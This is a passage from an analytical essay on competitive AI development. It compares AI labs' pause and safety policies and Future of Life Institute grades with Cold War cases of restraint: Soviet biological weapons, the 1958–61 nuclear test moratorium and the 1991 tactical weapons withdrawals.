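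If a leader stops, a runner-up with a policy like this one may gain a reason to pause. While the leader was racing, the runner-up had no lead, so its policy never called for a pause. After the leader's exit, the runner-up is in front, but it has a significant lead, and so a reason to pause under the policy, only if the third developer is far behind. In the basic contest, an exit reduces risk under the same condition. With a freeze, the stopped leader would still have the most capable system, so the runner-up might not count itself as the leader until it had overtaken that system.

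The rest of version 3.0 relies more on disclosure than on fixed limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a public roadmap of safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and also "no hard commitments". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's objections to the loss of the unilateral commitments and to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the company's Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost to Anthropic. They are evidence that the company accepts some losses for safety, but they do not show whether it would accept losing the lead.

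OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, also takes account of rivals, but based on their safeguards rather than their position in the race. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It could do so only if it judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledged the change publicly, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

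The last condition limits the ratchet that Armstrong and his co-authors described, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards only part of the way to a reckless rival's level. As in Polborn's model, what matters is how the least careful developer behaves. The clause would not be triggered if a careful leader left the race, and it would lose its main use if the most reckless firm left. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, so the clause may not last.

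In August 2026, both firms were more careful than these provisions required. Anthropic paused some training without claiming a significant lead, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards without making them conditional on other firms' safeguards. But both pauses were brief, and a rule about competitors matters most when a pause lasts long enough for a firm to lose its place.

### Ratings of safety practices

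If a larger lead makes developers more careful, trailing developers should be less careful on average. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. The three highest-graded firms were also the ones generally thought to be at the frontier.

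This pattern fits the models, but it also has other possible explanations. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, and the leading firms have larger safety teams and face more public scrutiny. Weaker systems may need fewer precautions. Some of the differences probably reflect beliefs, such as Zuckerberg's view that wide access makes AI safer, which Meta might keep even if it took the lead. The grades predate the 2026 pauses, so they cannot show whether any laggard became more or less careful when OpenAI or Anthropic held back. Testing that would require comparing the same laggard's practices before and after the pauses.

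A good grade does not mean that a firm's systems are safe. The most serious incident of the summer happened at OpenAI, one of the two best-rated firms. In Gan's model, danger depends on capability as well as safety knowledge, because more capable systems can do more damage when precautions fail. A lagging firm with a worse grade could therefore be less dangerous than the leader while it trails, but more dangerous if the leader stopped and it moved ahead.

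## States that gave up a technology first

The pauses at AI firms in 2026 lasted weeks, which is too short to show how a rival adapts. States have held back from weapons for years at a time, and historians can sometimes reconstruct what the other side believed. The Soviet Union broke a halt in nuclear testing in 1961, and it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States renounced such weapons in 1969. But when the United States withdrew nuclear weapons in 1991, the Soviet Union made cuts of its own.

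Three cases can show that a reaction is possible, but not how often to expect it. The rival was the Soviet Union each time, so the cases may reveal as much about one secretive state as about rivals in general. They also differ from a race to AGI in that the weapons earned no money, so no investors or customers were pushing for speed, and no contest had a point after which the loser could not recover. Both states also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, whereas a developer that gave up AGI might have nothing comparable if AGI proved as decisive as the race models assume.

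### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme through *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). He kept the chemical arsenal, promising only not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and continued biological research for defence, such as work on immunisation.

The United States gave up biological weapons but continued with related technologies, which makes this the closest of the three cases to narrow-only restraint. A later president could at first have reversed the decision, but it became an exit as the government destroyed its biological agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972 and then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

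The American government gave up biological weapons partly because it thought little of them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes the judgement that they "lacked military usefulness". Some Soviet defence officials agreed, believing that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s, had stagnated, and according to one of its scientists, the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks the American decision might have strengthened these officials' position. There was therefore some support for restraint in Moscow, as the relief view would predict.

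An AI leader that stopped because its systems frightened it would send rivals a different message, namely that the technology is powerful.

### Why the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet officials who wanted to close the programme lost, and at some point between 1969 and 1971 the government decided to build a much larger one that would use new genetic engineering techniques to make microbes deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. A secret 1971 edict set up Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and violated it for about 20 years. Zilinskas calls its programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world.

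Zilinskas credits the expansion mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme. Ovchinnikov wanted to rescue Soviet biology, which was far behind the West after Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's backing, had suppressed genetics for decades. Former colleagues recalled Ovchinnikov saying that nobody would fund ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal. Smirnov wanted to save his programme, and Zilinskas infers that he told sceptical colleagues that the Americans had lied and moved their weapons work to companies and universities.

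Several things made that claim easy to believe. American and foreign journalists watched the destruction of the American stocks, but when a Soviet delegation visited former weapons laboratories in August 1972, their conversion into cancer research centres had hardly begun. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970, an American army journal had published an article on engineered pathogens that would harm only certain races. Soviet officers may have taken it for official policy, since a similar article in their own press would have signalled approval.

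In the late 1960s, American intelligence agencies fed Moscow false information that the United States had a clandestine biological weapons programme, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who worked for them as a double agent. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether the deception had been too clever. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. An AI firm that had bluffed about its unreleased models would have similar trouble convincing rivals that it had stopped development.

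After the United States stopped developing biological weapons, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told staff at the secret laboratories that the American work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Staff who believed this feared falling behind, as the relief view describes, but the American exit could not remove that fear because they did not know it had happened. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

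Senior intelligence officials probably knew the truth, so the temptation view is more plausible for them. In 1971 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told the Politburo that the country would continue its military programmes and "gain the upper hand" over the West by the mid-1980s. But he was defending better relations with Washington, and his reported words do not mention biological weapons.

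The Soviet Union also had motives unrelated to the American decision. A Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and many of the former scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended target. So the American exit still left the Soviet Union with a rival to prepare for, as in the basic three-team contest.

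It is uncertain how much weight each motive deserves, because the Soviet documents on the decision remain classified and the scientists who later talked were not senior enough to know how their leaders reached it. The American stop did not prevent the Soviet expansion, but the evidence does not show that the stop caused it.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. They used interviews, hospital lists and gravestones to work out where most of the patients had been during the day that week. About nine in ten of these had been in a strip four kilometres long, running downwind from the compound to the edge of the city. Livestock died in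 villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Compound 19, a Soviet facility, mass-produced microbes for weapons. A faulty filter let anthrax spores out, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome*, which relies partly on Ken Alibek, a former Soviet scientist.

Race pressure is a weak explanation for the accident. The United States had closed its offensive programme years earlier, and none of these accounts describes managers skipping precautions to get ahead of the Americans. Staff who believed the KGB's briefings may have felt some pressure anyway. But the army had put the plant in a city in the 1940s, and the programme had a long history of accidents. In 1937 a scientist who had unknowingly infected himself with plague travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox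 virus from an open-air weapons test on an Aral Sea island reached a passing research ship. By Zilinskas's count, an infected scientist on board passed it to 11 people, five of whom died.

Secrecy explains the response to the Sverdlovsk accident better than it explains the accident itself. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and posters warned residents about it. Military personnel took little or no part in the medical response. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April. At least 14 people had died by 10 April, according to dates collected by Meselson and colleagues. A warning from the compound might have saved some of them, since anthrax is easier to treat early. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

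The ban on biological weapons probably deepened this secrecy. Zilinskas explains that the Soviet programme was classified above even the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. But Soviet leaders had hidden their work on biological weapons long before the ban. In 1938 they were dismayed when a marshal boasted in public that the country was ready to use such weapons. An AI developer that promised to stop and then cheated would also have to hide its work from outside evaluators and anyone else who might notice that the work was unsafe.

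The deception also lasted a long time. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals after press reports of the outbreak and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much more. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) recounts how Soviet leaders debated the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War while rebuffing British and American protests. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

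The Soviet programme clearly grew faster after the American exit. Its safety practices were poor both before and after 1969, so the accidents do not show that the exit changed them. Total risk could have risen or fallen, because the United States could no longer have an accident with its own weapons stocks, but the remaining programme was larger and was working on more dangerous microbes. The Sverdlovsk accident fits Gan's model better than the basic contest, because the programme did harm without winning any race.

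### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons but stopped testing first, announcing its halt in March 1958. The table shows the main steps that followed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces a unilateral halt, days after finishing a large series of tests |
| 22 August 1958 | President Eisenhower offers to suspend American tests for a year once talks begin |
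| 12 September to 30 October 1958 | The United States runs a last series of tests in Nevada |
| 31 October 1958 | Talks begin in Geneva and the United States stops testing |
| Early November 1958 | The Soviet Union, which has resumed testing, carries out its last tests before joining the halt |
| 30 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it will test again |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union and then the United States resume testing |

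Both the Soviet Union and the United States rushed to finish nuclear tests before they stopped. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had just completed tests "of unprecedented intensity" and had kept the right to resume if the United States carried out its already announced series. Six months later, the United States fitted as many tests as it could into the weeks before its own halt. An AI leader that announced a future date for stopping would have the same reason to fit in one last large training run.

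The Soviet announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. But Eisenhower offered to stop testing only after experts from both sides had agreed that a ban could be monitored, a conclusion he welcomed in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). His offer was conditional on the Soviet Union not testing. When Soviet tests continued into November, as he noted in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), the United States could have resumed its own, but it held back, and the Soviet tests soon ended.

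The halt in nuclear testing was a freeze on both sides, since each could resume at any time. Neither could be sure the other had stopped, because the two governments never agreed on how to inspect underground explosions. According to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023), the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory because it feared they would expose exaggerated claims about its weapons. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in 1960.

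The pressure to resume grew during the halt. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) lists Soviet reasons for wanting new tests, including missile defences, very powerful bombs and lighter warheads. According to the full text in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), the analysts also thought that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. That expectation would have given the Soviet Union little reason to wait, as in the earlier example of a freeze. The analysts could not rule out that the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the halt, in which case some of the new tests would build on the results.

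The halt in nuclear testing slowed tests on both sides for almost three years, but weapons designers kept working, and the Soviet Union broke it with a large series of tests. More nuclear tests took place the following year, 1962, than in any other year. Care is harder to separate from speed here, because the main public danger was fallout, which depended on both the number of tests and where they took place. The White House (1961) called the Soviet decision "a hazard to every human being". When the Americans resumed testing in Nevada, they took more care by doing most of it underground, although they also tested in the Pacific. The halt therefore reduced the total danger while it lasted, but the rush of tests afterwards undid at least part of the gain.

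### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for use in battle. He did this without waiting for a treaty and challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced his own cuts eight days later. Bush promised further cuts in January 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the next day. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut ever made in so short a time.

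The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that Gorbachev's promises would move almost 75% of Soviet tactical warheads into central storage or destroy them, though this would take at least several years. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, neither side's promises had legal force or included any means of verification.

The Soviet Union matched the American cuts without verification, probably because it already wanted to make them. Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe. Some of the long-range missiles Gorbachev counted among his cuts were already out of service, according to an American intelligence paper reproduced in The Black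 Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. As with Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, the rival gave up little by matching. Enmity was also lower, because relations had improved greatly by 1991.

The withdrawals were a partial exit, since both states destroyed some kinds of weapon and kept others. Both arsenals shrank, and guards could protect warheads in central storage more easily than warheads scattered among army units, so care probably rose and total risk probably fell. But these were finished weapons that each side could do without. A leader that stopped short of general AI would be asking its rivals to give up something nobody had built and whose value they could only guess.

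A state could match a rival's restraint in one field and still be dishonest about another. The Soviet Union was still running its biological weapons programme while Gorbachev was cutting tactical warheads in October 1991, and Yeltsin did not order the programme to stop until the following year. An AI firm could likewise copy a leader's public safety measures while continuing to race in training that its evaluators could not see.
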